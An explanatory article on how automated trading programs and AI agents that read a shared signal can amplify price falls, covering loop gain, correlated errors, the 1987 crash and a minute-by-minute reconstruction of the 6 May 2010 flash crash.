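# Feedback loops and flash crashes among automated agents that react to a shared signal

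## How agents reading one source can set off a runaway reaction

A feedback loop among automated agents arises when many programs read the same source, act on it at about the same time, and thereby change what they read next. An agent here is any program that reads information and acts on it, from a one-line rule that sells a share when its price falls below a set level to a large language model that follows the news and places orders. The source, or shared signal, may be a price, a headline or the status page of an online service. Agents that run the same or similar decision rules form an agent fleet, whether one company operates them all or thousands of people each operate one.

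Financial markets have the longest record of such loops, because programs have traded there for decades and exchanges log and timestamp every order. The typical accident is the flash crash, a steep price fall that mostly reverses within minutes or hours, as happened to US shares on 6 May 2010.

### How a sale moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, listing the offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the lowest ask for a stock is $10.02 and the bids are those in the table. A holder sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at whatever prices are available. The exchange matches the order with the highest bid first and works downwards.

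| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares the sale takes | Shares still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.95 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $9.80 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $9.60 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The seller receives $9,978, only $22 less than 1,000 shares would have fetched at $10.00. The sale has a larger effect on the book, lowering the highest bid by 1%, to $9.90. This drop is called the price impact of the sale. If buyers had wanted 5,000 shares at $10.00, the same order would have left the highest bid unchanged. Traders would call that second book more liquid, meaning that they could buy or sell more shares without moving the price much.

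Much of the liquidity in a modern market comes from market makers, firms that post bids and asks at the same time and earn the difference, which is two cents in this example. Many are high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. If a market maker has just bought at $9.95 and the highest bid is now $9.90, it has a paper loss, and its program may cancel or lower its remaining bids. Liquidity can therefore disappear just when sellers need it.

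### Once round the loop

Suppose five other holders each have a program that sells 100 shares when the highest bid has fallen by 1% within a minute. The signal is the new highest bid of $9.90. Each program reads it, compares it with the bid a minute earlier and sends a sell order. Together the five sell 500 shares, which uses up the demand at $9.90 and lowers the highest bid to $9.80. The new bid triggers any programs set to sell after a 2% fall. If they also sell 500 shares, the highest bid drops to $9.60, although the first seller left the market two rounds ago. If a market maker had cancelled the $9.80 bid before the first five programs sold, their orders alone would have lowered the highest bid to $9.60.

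In each round, the programs read the signal, decide what to do, and act, which changes the signal. Whether the rounds shrink or grow depends on the loop gain, the ratio of each move to the one that caused it. The loop also ends when the programs have nothing left to sell, or when buyers who think the share is worth $10 notice that it costs $9.60. If enough of these buyers return quickly, the price recovers and the fall is called a flash crash.

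This sequence occurred on the cryptocurrency exchange GDAX on 22 June 2017, when a multimillion-dollar sale of ether pushed the price from $317.81 to $224.48. The drop triggered about 800 automatic sales. Some were stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level), and others were forced sales of holdings that customers had bought with borrowed money. Within minutes, ether traded as low as $0.10.

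An agent that runs on a language model follows the same loop, but with more steps between receiving a signal and placing an order. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the research, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) divide the process into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, after which the market's response feeds into the next decision. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) places such agents at the end of a progression in which programs first took over applying fixed rules, then making predictions, and now the whole process from reading information to placing orders. This makes cascades harder to foresee, because even an agent's owner may not know at what point it will decide to sell, whereas the owner of a stop-loss order chooses the price that triggers it.

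### Reacting alike, copying, and acting at the same moment

A price can set off repeated rounds of selling because the agents' own sales change it, whereas a headline stays the same however they react. If a thousand programs sell on the news that a drug trial has failed, the price may drop violently because they all sell at once, but the headline gives them no reason to sell again. In practice, a headline often causes the first sales, and the resulting fall in price then triggers programs that never read the news. Outside finance, a server's status page can work like a price. If a fleet of agents leaves a slow server for its backup, the backup slows down, the status page shows the change, and the fleet moves back.

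Herding can mean either copying or common response. In copying, an agent sells because another agent sold. In common response, both sell because they read the same signal and have similar rules, and neither needs any information about the other. If the second agent would still have sold on the same signal without the first agent's sale, it is common response. The distinction is less clear when the signal is a price, because one agent's sale moves the price that the next agent reads. An agent that sells on a falling price is in effect responding to other agents' sales.

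Trading agents could move into or out of an asset en masse without conferring, if they respond alike to the same signal. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech as deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents that react similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Public worry tends towards copying or outright coordination. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, asked what would happen if agents began to confer with one another and traded en masse. A ban on communication between agents, or a rule that hid their trades from one another, might stop copying but would do little about a thousand agents that read the same headline with the same model.

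The timing of agents' readings also affects whether their orders bunch up. Some agents receive a stream that delivers every change in the signal as it happens, so their orders cluster just after an event. Others poll, which means they check the signal at intervals, and the time between checks is their decision cycle. The US retail broker Robinhood (2026) has announced a polling feature, Loops, that lets a customer tell an agent to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. Polling agents' orders can collide even when nothing has happened. Suppose 600 agents with a decision cycle of one minute are selling. If their readings are spread evenly across the minute, ten agents act each second, and new bids have time to arrive between sales. If all 600 read the signal at the start of the minute, their orders hit the same few bids together.

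Three remedies act on different parts of the loop. A circuit breaker stops or limits activity once a measured quantity, such as the fall in a price, crosses a threshold. A speed bump deliberately delays an order's execution after it is sent. Randomized timing adds a random delay, called jitter, before each agent reads the signal or acts, so that the agents do not all do so at the same moment.

### How far AI agents trade today

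*AI in Trading* (2026), a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, reports that many firms already leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes. Language models play a much smaller part, and the review found no generative AI in direct trading. The practitioners the board consulted mostly use AI in one module of a larger system, for example to forecast prices and volumes for a conventional program that splits and sends the orders. The review also describes limits on price and order size, set outside the AI, that check its output before anything reaches the market. Two firms with similar forecasts may still trade alike, even if no AI sends an order.

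The Bank of England takes much the same view. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. She cited the same industry review, so both statements are based on a single source, which consists of what trading firms report about themselves.

In a survey by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, about 730 firms listed 836 uses of AI as of the third quarter of 2025 (*AI adoption and trends in securities markets*, 2026). Ten of these were in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in automated investment advice. ESMA classed 17% of the uses as agentic and 5% as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. The survey may well miss the firms that trade most, because Portugal and Malta supplied more than 40% of the respondents, while the Netherlands, home to several large high-frequency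 traders, supplied only eight.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a far higher figure, with 52% of the finance firms surveyed adopting agentic AI. Seers, who covered Breeden's speech for Reuters, wrote that these firms were already using it, but that is true only if pilots count, since 29% of firms were piloting agentic AI and 23% had gone further. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions, so the 52% is a poor guide to trading. The survey's data on AI providers is more relevant to shared reactions. Of the industry respondents, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. Those percentages cover every purpose, but agents at unrelated firms could come to have similar decision rules because they use models from the same providers.

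Retail investors have gone further than the wholesale firms in the February review. Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform in May 2026, and by late September more than 150,000 had opened accounts to do so. It then announced agents inside its app that need no technical skill. A customer picks a model, from OpenAI or Anthropic in the version Roberts saw, and instructs it in plain English. Roberts put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and noted that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

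Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts described these uses as transactions, but a use of a tool need not be a trade. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, which looks more like frequent reading than frequent trading. On the October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, the company reported more than $250 million in agentic accounts, compared with nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. That is about 0.06%, too little to have much effect on the price of a large company's shares, though it could matter for a thinly traded stock.

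The conditions for a fleet still exist. Robinhood's in-app agents have the same dozens of market data sources by default, and customers can add others, such as an $8-a-month service that detects stocks gaining attention on social media. If two customers choose the same model, give it similar instructions and subscribe to the same feed, their agents belong to the same fleet without either customer knowing it. For now, a person usually approves each trade, because the agents ask for approval unless the customer turns that setting off. This fits Gong's expectation that supervised agents with limited discretion are the most plausible near-term state. Requiring approval may also spread orders out over time, because some people respond faster than others, but that protection disappears if customers turn approval off.

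### What kinds of evidence exist

AI agents control so little money that most of the evidence on large fleets has to come from older trading programs or artificial settings. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when a reaction grows or dies out, provided they accept the models' assumptions about how agents behave. They can also use order records from real crashes to establish who sold, in what sequence, and who stopped buying, though each reconstruction covers only one event. When a news report is false, the price move shows how strongly traders respond to the signal alone, because the reported event never happened.

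Trading records over months or years can show how often automated traders take the same side on ordinary days, but they seldom show whether the traders copied one another or responded to the same signal in the same way. To find that out, researchers need experiments and simulated markets, where they can change the model, the instructions or the information that agents receive and keep everything else fixed, though it is uncertain how far the results apply to real markets. Some tests of trading agents also don't measure feedback. Xia and colleagues found 185 relevant studies, of which 80 tested an agent's trading decisions in what they call a closed loop, and 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. But a closed-loop test can be a replay of past prices, which don't change however much the agent sells.

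## What the models predict when many agents share a signal

In a large group of agents, independent mistakes mostly cancel. If a thousand agents each misjudge a stock's value at random, about as many buy too much as sell too much, and their average order is close to the right one. Adding more agents does not average out the mistakes they have in common.

### Mistakes that do not average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's order into two parts. One part pushes the price towards what the share is worth. The remainder reflects everything else that influences the agent, such as a recent trend or the tone of a news story. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ the average correlation between the remainders of two agents. With N agents, the variance of the average remainder is

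(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The variance of the sum of the N remainders contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different agents. Dividing by N² gives the formula. Adding agents shrinks its first term towards zero but does not change its second, the correlation floor.

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.0007σ² + 0.3σ², or 0.3007σ². The average of N independent agents has a variance of σ²/N, so this fleet's average varies as much as that of 1/0.3007, or about 3.3, independent agents. In general, this effective number is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. At the same correlation, it is also about 3.3 for a hundred agents or a million.

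*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to clients who take investment advice from AI agents. One provider has about 80% of the world's chatbot usage, so the clients' views vary like those of about 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients over any number of providers would raise this figure only to 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree (Ross and colleagues measured a floor of about half a single model's variance). Both estimates depend heavily on the share of variance in agents' views that comes from their clients' own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 40% without a source. The 2.0 figure would fall to 1.5 if that share were 20%, and rise to about 12 if it were 90%.

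Correlation is not always harmful. If all the agents buy a share because it is underpriced, they correct its price sooner. The formula also has no feedback loop, since the agents' actions don't change the signal they read next. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, show that correlated signals alone make prices more volatile but do not amplify a shock. In Kohli's simulated market, moving from independent views to a single provider caused crowding in particular shares but did not increase market-wide selling, because agents who changed their view mostly moved money from one share to another.

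The effective number is one of the easier predictions to test. A regulator would need only the sum of the agents' orders in each period, with each agent's orders scaled to its usual order size, and could compare how much that sum varies with how much it would vary if the agents were independent. The prediction's main weakness is that it assumes a single fixed ρ. If agents agree more in a panic than in an ordinary month, an estimate from ordinary months will overstate how diverse the fleet is during a panic.

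### How far a first fall can grow

A shared mistake becomes a cascade only if the price change it causes triggers further orders. Suppose the programs in a market together sell $4 billion of shares for every 1% fall, and every $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 0.2%. A first fall of 1% then causes a second of 0.8%, which causes a third of 0.64%, and so on. The ratio of each fall to the one before is the loop gain, κ, which here is 0.8. If the first fall is Δp, the total fall is Δp(1 + κ + κ² + …) = Δp/(1 − κ), as long as κ is below 1.

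| Loop gain κ | Total after a first fall of 1% | Rounds until 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 90 |

At a gain of 1 the sum has no limit. The gain is proportional to the money that follows the selling rule, so in this example a quarter more money would raise the gain from 0.8 to 1. Small errors in measuring the gain can also cause large errors in the predicted fall. A regulator who estimated the gain at 0.8 when it was really 0.95 would expect a quarter of the actual fall.

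The formula assumes that every sale moves the price as far as the one before. Kohli's simulation instead uses a square-root law that researchers have found for large orders, under which doubling the effect on the price takes four times as much selling. This impact is concave, meaning each further sale adds less than the last, so cascades are self-limiting. Suppose the gain is 1.2 when the selling starts. Once the backlog of sales that the market has yet to absorb is four times as large, the gain has halved to 0.6 and each round of selling is smaller than the last. Higher volatility raises the gain because the same order then moves the price further. If volatility doubled while the backlog quadrupled, the gain would still be 1.2.

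The square-root law suits orders that traders spread out while new bids arrive, so it is a poor guide to a burst of selling within seconds. In the earlier order book, the first sale and the two rounds after it lowered the highest bid by 10, 10 and 20 cents, a gain of 1 and then 2, because the book was thinner further down and nobody had time to refill it.

The outcome also depends on where traders post new bids. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, simulates a market with 30 investors who have borrowed to buy an asset and must sell if their losses use up too much of their own money. When traders posted bids around a fixed fundamental value, none of these investors ever had to sell, even with holdings worth eight times their own money. When traders posted bids around the latest price instead, the investors' sales set off more sales without any outside shock,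 and one side of the order book was empty for 66% of events.

Novotny found that the chance of a crisis rose gradually as the bids lost their tie to fundamental value, with no sharp tipping point between the two states. This suggests that the sharp threshold at κ = 1 reflects the simple formula more than it reflects real markets. The onset depended on how far the price could fall before the first forced sale. For an investor whose holdings are L times their own money, and whose lender requires them to keep a fraction m of the holdings' value as their own, this buffer is (1/L − m)/(1 − m). With L at 8, a fall of 2.8% forces a sale if m is 10%, and a fall of 7.9% does if m is 5%.

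Estimates of the gain in real or realistic markets are well below 1. Meng and Chen derive the same expression, 1/(1 − κ), from a different model, in which AI systems learn from prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. They estimate the gain at 0.15 to 0.35 from the holdings that US institutions reported between 2013 and 2024, enough to make extreme losses 18–54% larger. They infer the strength of the feedback indirectly, from how long prices stay away from fundamental value, and quarterly holdings data cannot capture a cascade that lasts ten minutes.

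They also propose a test of whether AI-driven institutions suffer because they share a signal or because of debt. If the shared signal is the cause, the institutions should err together in both calm and stressed markets, so the spread of their returns should stay about the same. If debt is the cause, the spread should widen under stress because some institutions sell sooner than others. Among institutions that Meng and Chen class as AI-driven, the spread was 1.08 times as wide under stress, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. Among the rest, it was 1.41 times as wide. With few crises in the data, the test could easily have missed a real but modest widening among the AI-driven institutions.

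In Kohli's simulation, the loop gain added surprisingly little to predictions of extreme losses. A regulator could estimate the gain from two slopes: how far prices move when agents trade, and how much agents trade after prices move. Kohli included this estimate in a fragility index, which explained 56% of the variation in later extreme losses across simulated markets that weren't used to fit it. The index also explained 56% without the gain. Most of the damage came from agents initially selling together, and little came from repeated rounds of selling. But Kohli's agents act once a day, so the simulation leaves out the fast loops for which the gain should matter most.

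### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The best-known selling rule of this kind is portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as they fall to limit a fund's losses. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 sets a minimum value of $80 and keeps three times the difference, or $60, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $54 and the whole fund $94. Three times the new difference of $14 is $42, so the fund must sell $12 of shares. According to Kohli, funds held $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio-insurance formulas in October 1987. If all of them had used this version, a 10% fall would have required them to sell $12–18 billion of shares.

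That was a small fraction of the value of US shares, yet on 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) built a model to explain how so little selling could cause so large a drop without significant news. Investors in the model learn from prices. When the price falls, an investor with no information of their own cannot tell whether the selling comes from a formula or from somebody with bad news, so they become less willing to buy. The market is therefore much less liquid than traditional models imply, and crashes can occur even with relatively little portfolio insurance.

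Krause's lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*, attribute this to the shape of demand. People normally buy more of a share when it gets cheaper, but insured funds sell it. If there are enough of these funds, total demand falls along with the price over some range. No price in that range is stable, so a slight change in information can make the price jump from the top of the range to the bottom. The loop's gain is above 1 inside the range and below 1 outside it.

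Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, trace the crash to a mistake traders made while prices were rising. Insured funds also buy as prices rise. Other traders underestimated how much of the buying followed formulas, attributed it to people with good news, and bid prices too high. As traders learned how much portfolio insurance there was, they abandoned those conclusions and prices dropped.

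The two accounts differ over whether the price before the crash or the price after it was wrong. They agree that other traders could not tell formula trades from informed ones, so the danger comes partly from nobody knowing how many traders follow a formula. Today's trading agents pose the same danger, since even their owners cannot tell how many agents there are. Neither account predicts a quick rebound, yet the Dow regained more than half of the day's loss within two trading days. It did not return to its pre-crash level until January 1989, and that recovery was far too slow for the episode to count as a flash crash.

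### Old information sends everyone to the same place

So far each agent has known the current price. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* examines what happens when the signal is out of date. In the model, a stream of tasks arrives at a group of servers. Each task chooses a server, waits in its queue and leaves when done. It bases its choice on a bulletin board that lists the length of every queue but is updated only at intervals.

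If the board is always current, joining the shortest queue works best. If the board is even slightly out of date, joining the shortest queue can be worse than picking a server at random, especially when the servers are busy. Suppose there are 100 servers, each able to finish one task per second on average, and 90 tasks arrive every second. The board shows ten idle servers. Until the next update, all the tasks go to those ten, so each receives nine tasks a second and completes one, while the other 90 servers run out of work. The updated board then lists a different set of servers as idle, and the next tasks all go to those.

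In the remedy that Mitzenmacher studies, each task looks up only two servers on the board, chosen at random, and joins the one with the shorter listed queue. In the example, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is among the ten idle servers, so those ten receive about 17 tasks a second between them, or 1.7 each. They still get more than an equal share, which is useful because they have room, but their queues grow far more slowly than when tasks use the whole board. Each idle server would get 2.4 tasks a second if tasks looked up three random servers, and 0.9 if they chose a server blindly.

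The best strategy depends on how old the board's information is. A server listed as idle that receives 1.7 tasks a second will eventually have a long queue, so choosing a server at random works best if updates are rare enough. Over a wide range of shorter update intervals in Mitzenmacher's simulations, using the board to compare two randomly chosen servers worked better than choosing one at random, comparing three or comparing them all. This was true with 100 servers and with eight.

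Giving tasks different views of the queues also helps. When every task saw the queues as they had been a fixed time earlier, tasks still rushed to the shortest queue. When the delay varied randomly from task to task, with the same average, waiting times fell sharply under every strategy that used the board, because tasks arriving together saw different information and made different choices. Some tasks also had nearly current information, and Mitzenmacher found that a wider spread of delays, which gives more tasks a fresh view, worked better than a narrow one. Adding jitter to an existing delay would separate the agents without giving any of them fresher information, so it should help less than these results suggest.

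This prediction is easy to test, since engineers can log queues and change the update interval. The developers of TranSend, a distributed web system, noticed rapid swings in their queues after they set the load information to update periodically. They largely solved the problem by adding each new task to the load information as soon as it was assigned to a server.

In the model, each task chooses a server once, and the servers always have enough total capacity, so the queues rise and fall but the load cannot grow without limit. The model leaves out agents that give up on a slow server and send the same request to another, which would add work just when the servers were behind. It also leaves out prices. When many agents buy the same share at once, its price rises, which gives later buyers a reason to stay out if they see the new price in time.

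### Giving a public signal too much weight

Agents may also have information of their own besides the signal that everyone reads. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, ask how they combine the two when each wants to be right and also wants to act like the others. Each agent receives a public signal y and a private signal x about some true value. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, and it is α for the public signal and β for the private one. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight that agents put on matching the others. Each agent's best action is then

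[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

If the public and private signals are equally precise and r is 0, an agent gives them equal weight. At r = 0.5 the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight, and at r = 0.9 it gets 91%. This is rational because an agent cannot see the others' private signals but knows that they have all read the public one, which makes it the best available guide to what they will do.

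This raises the correlation floor. With equal precision and r = 0, the errors of two agents have a correlation of 0.5, so the average action of a large population varies as much as the average of two independent agents. At r = 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the effective number of independent agents falls to 1.25. Private errors cancel across the population, but any error in the public signal remains in the average action.

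Morris and Shin concluded that a more accurate public signal can leave people worse off. Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this rarely happens. The harm requires the public signal's precision, α, to be below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, where β is the precision of each agent's private information. This means the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as the private information, and official statistics or a major news service will seldom be that imprecise. If the two are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong replied to Svensson that the original result holds in principle and that the disagreement is about its size.

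Changing the setting can strengthen or weaken the case against disclosure. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found a considerably stronger case against it when a central bank can act on the economy as well as make announcements. Gao (2007), in *Keynesian Beauty Contest, Accounting Disclosure, and Market Efficiency*, found that in a stock market public information always brings prices closer to value, although it also biases them towards the public signal. Researchers disagree about whether a shared signal does harm on balance, but they agree that agents give it extra weight, at least when those agents want to match one another.

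For automated agents, the prediction depends on that condition. A program that sells at a fixed price is not designed to match other agents, so r is 0 and only the ordinary correlation remains. An agent whose owner judges it against other investors, or one that profits by selling ahead of a crowd, has reason to predict what the rest will do. Some agents do better by differing from others, for example by avoiding a trade that too many have made, and Morris and Shin show that these agents give the public signal too little weight. Experimenters can test the theory in a laboratory by setting r through the payoffs they offer. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports such a test of a version in which people also choose what to pay attention to. In theory, they overreact twice, because they pay more attention to the public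 signal and then give it more weight.

### Copying, and why prices discourage it

In all these models, agents respond to a common signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described information cascades, in which agents can end up acting alike by copying earlier choices. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Each has a private signal that is more likely right than wrong and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even if their own signal is bad, because two apparent good signals outweigh one bad one. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their signal, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position.

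The whole population can settle on the wrong choice in this way. If each signal is right 70% of the time, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal, a wrong cascade forms about 16% of the time, however many people there are. A modest piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because everyone knows that the crowd's choice rests on a few early signals.

Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed why this argument does not carry over directly to financial markets. In the cascade model, the cost of adopting a product stays the same, while the price of a share rises as people buy it. After two purchases, the price already reflects the good news they imply. A third trader with a bad signal therefore thinks the share is worth less than its price, and sells. Because traders keep acting on their own information, the price continues to incorporate it and no cascade forms.

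Herding returns in their model when traders are uncertain about more than the share's value. If they do not know how many other traders are well informed, they may mistake a run of uninformed purchases for a sign of good news, much as Jacklin and colleagues suppose investors did before the 1987 crash. A moving price discourages copying only among traders who have private information worth acting on, so it does not prevent agents from reacting in the same way to a shared signal.

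### Speed and the race to sell first

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) combines several of these mechanisms in a game-theoretic model. In the model, AI worsens existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, because AI systems process information better, rely on common data and act fast. AI also strengthens strategic complementarity, meaning that one investor's reason to sell grows as others sell. The earlier order book shows this incentive on a small scale, since the first 200 shares fetched $10.00 each and the last 300 only $9.95. An investor who expects a rush wants to sell before the others, and an investor with a slow program should sell at a weaker warning. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises will be faster and more severe.

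Speed makes a crisis quicker, but it is less obvious that it makes the crisis worse. In the loop-gain formula, a gain of 0.8 multiplies the first fall by five whether a round takes a day or a millisecond. However, speed can raise the gain itself by giving potential buyers too little time to act. If the 21 rounds take 21 days, investors who think the share is cheap have time to notice and place bids, but if they take 21 milliseconds, the programs have only the bids that were there at the start. Exchanges could test this effect with their own records by comparing how far the price moves when traders sell the same quantity within a second and over an hour. Whether AI makes a whole crisis more severe is harder to establish, because no record shows how the same shock would have unfolded among slower agents.

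## What reconstructions of real crashes show

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-Mini trades only on one exchange, run by CME Group, which records the account behind every trade. Researchers can therefore follow who sold to whom second by second, which is much harder for shares that trade on a dozen exchanges.

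Two reconstructions use these records. One is a joint staff report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US regulators of shares and futures. MarketWatch reprinted an edited version as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The other, *The Flash Crash* (2017) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, covers more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it, which let the researchers compare the same traders in ordinary conditions and in a collapse. The regulators relied partly on an early version of this paper, so the two works are not independent.

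### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Buyers were already scarce by early afternoon, as bad news about Greek government debt unsettled the markets. Bids in the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, more than one and a half times the value of the remaining bids.

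| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls by a further 1.7%, and bids drop below 1% of their morning level |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:47 | Some large companies' shares reach their lowest prices |
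| 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The selling program reacted to one signal, the number of contracts traded. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. Over the previous three days, an average of about 99 contracts had traded per second. At that pace, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell its 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

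Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because the same contract can change hands many times. High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts that the program sold, and they soon began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

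The gain of this loop is 9% of the number of contracts traded as a result of each contract the program sells. If each sale led to about 11 trades in total, the gain would be 1, and the program would not slow down until it had nothing left to sell. The real figure is hard to estimate because much of the trading would have happened anyway. The day's total volume was more than double the average of the previous three days.

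### How falling prices drove out buyers

High-frequency traders were also reacting to the price. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this group, choosing those that traded most often while holding few contracts at any time. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. During the fall they accumulated about 3,300, close to that maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000, adding to the selling they had been absorbing.

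The fast trading programs had behaved in much the same way on the three previous days. They tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell as it fell, the opposite of what a traditional market maker does. They were also good at selling just before a drop. They normally made 34% of the sales to traders bidding the best price, but they made 55% of the last 100 such sales before those bids ran out. At the new, lower price, their share fell to 15%. This fits a theory in which the fastest programs sell to slower traders who have not had time to cancel their bids.

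Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant overall change in how the fastest traders' holdings moved with the price as it collapsed on 6 May. The crash therefore did not require these firms to malfunction or behave in a new way. A regulator could have observed the same pattern on an ordinary day, when no seller was large enough to make it dangerous. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, and some who had been active earlier in the week did not trade at all on 6 May.

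In the stock market, many firms had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond a threshold, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff told regulators that they had then worried about faulty price data, and about exchanges later cancelling some trades and leaving their firms with unwanted positions. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. In response, many firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

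The firms paused in common response to the same falling prices, each applying its own threshold. A single firm could have paused to protect itself with little harm to others. But when many firms paused together, sellers found fewer bids, so each sale moved prices further and more firms reached their thresholds.

### From futures to single stocks

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the fall from futures to shares. They bought the E-Mini when it became cheap and sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share, or the shares of companies in the index. By 2:45:27, SPY had fallen by more than 6%.

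Some of the worst falls in individual stocks came after the futures had started to recover. According to CME Group, Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-Mini trading resumed. Falling share prices had triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders. Brokers often send such orders to trading firms that fill them from their own holdings, but these firms were sending most of them to the exchanges, where few bids remained.

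The one-cent trades came from stub quotes. Market makers had to keep a bid and an ask posted at all times, and one that wanted to stop trading could comply by bidding one cent, which it never expected anyone to accept. When the real bids ran out, orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. They involved more than 300 securities, but over 98% of the shares that changed hands did so within 10% of their 2:40 price.

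### Competing explanations

The futures exchange, CME Group (2010), objected to the regulators' emphasis on the selling program. It said that its markets had functioned properly and that the sale was a genuine hedge, meant to protect the fund company's other investments. It added that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is a poor measure of harm, because the program aimed for 9% however fast the market was trading. Much of the volume also came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves.

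A more useful comparison is between the program and the market's long-term buyers and sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000 net. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, long-term buying would have slightly exceeded long-term selling if everyone else had acted the same way. Others might have acted differently, though, since the falling price probably attracted some buyers and frightened other traders into selling.

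In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva adjust the size of a sale for how quickly its market normally trades. They find that sales that seemed small, including the one in 2010, were large enough to cause crashes.

Nanex, a market data firm, defended the seller on different grounds, arguing that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it never took a bid and could not have used up the order book directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found that only half of the program's orders could wait like this. The other half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

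The program's size does not explain when prices recovered. When trading resumed, it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them in under six minutes while prices rose rapidly. It had sold fewer during the 13 minutes of decline. The program followed the same rule and sold faster during the recovery, so the difference must have come from buyers' willingness to trade. The program probably supplied much of the initial selling pressure, while the shortage of buyers determined how far the price fell. Chilton (2010) likewise said in *Crash Cart*, a statement as a CFTC commissioner, that there was "no one culprit".

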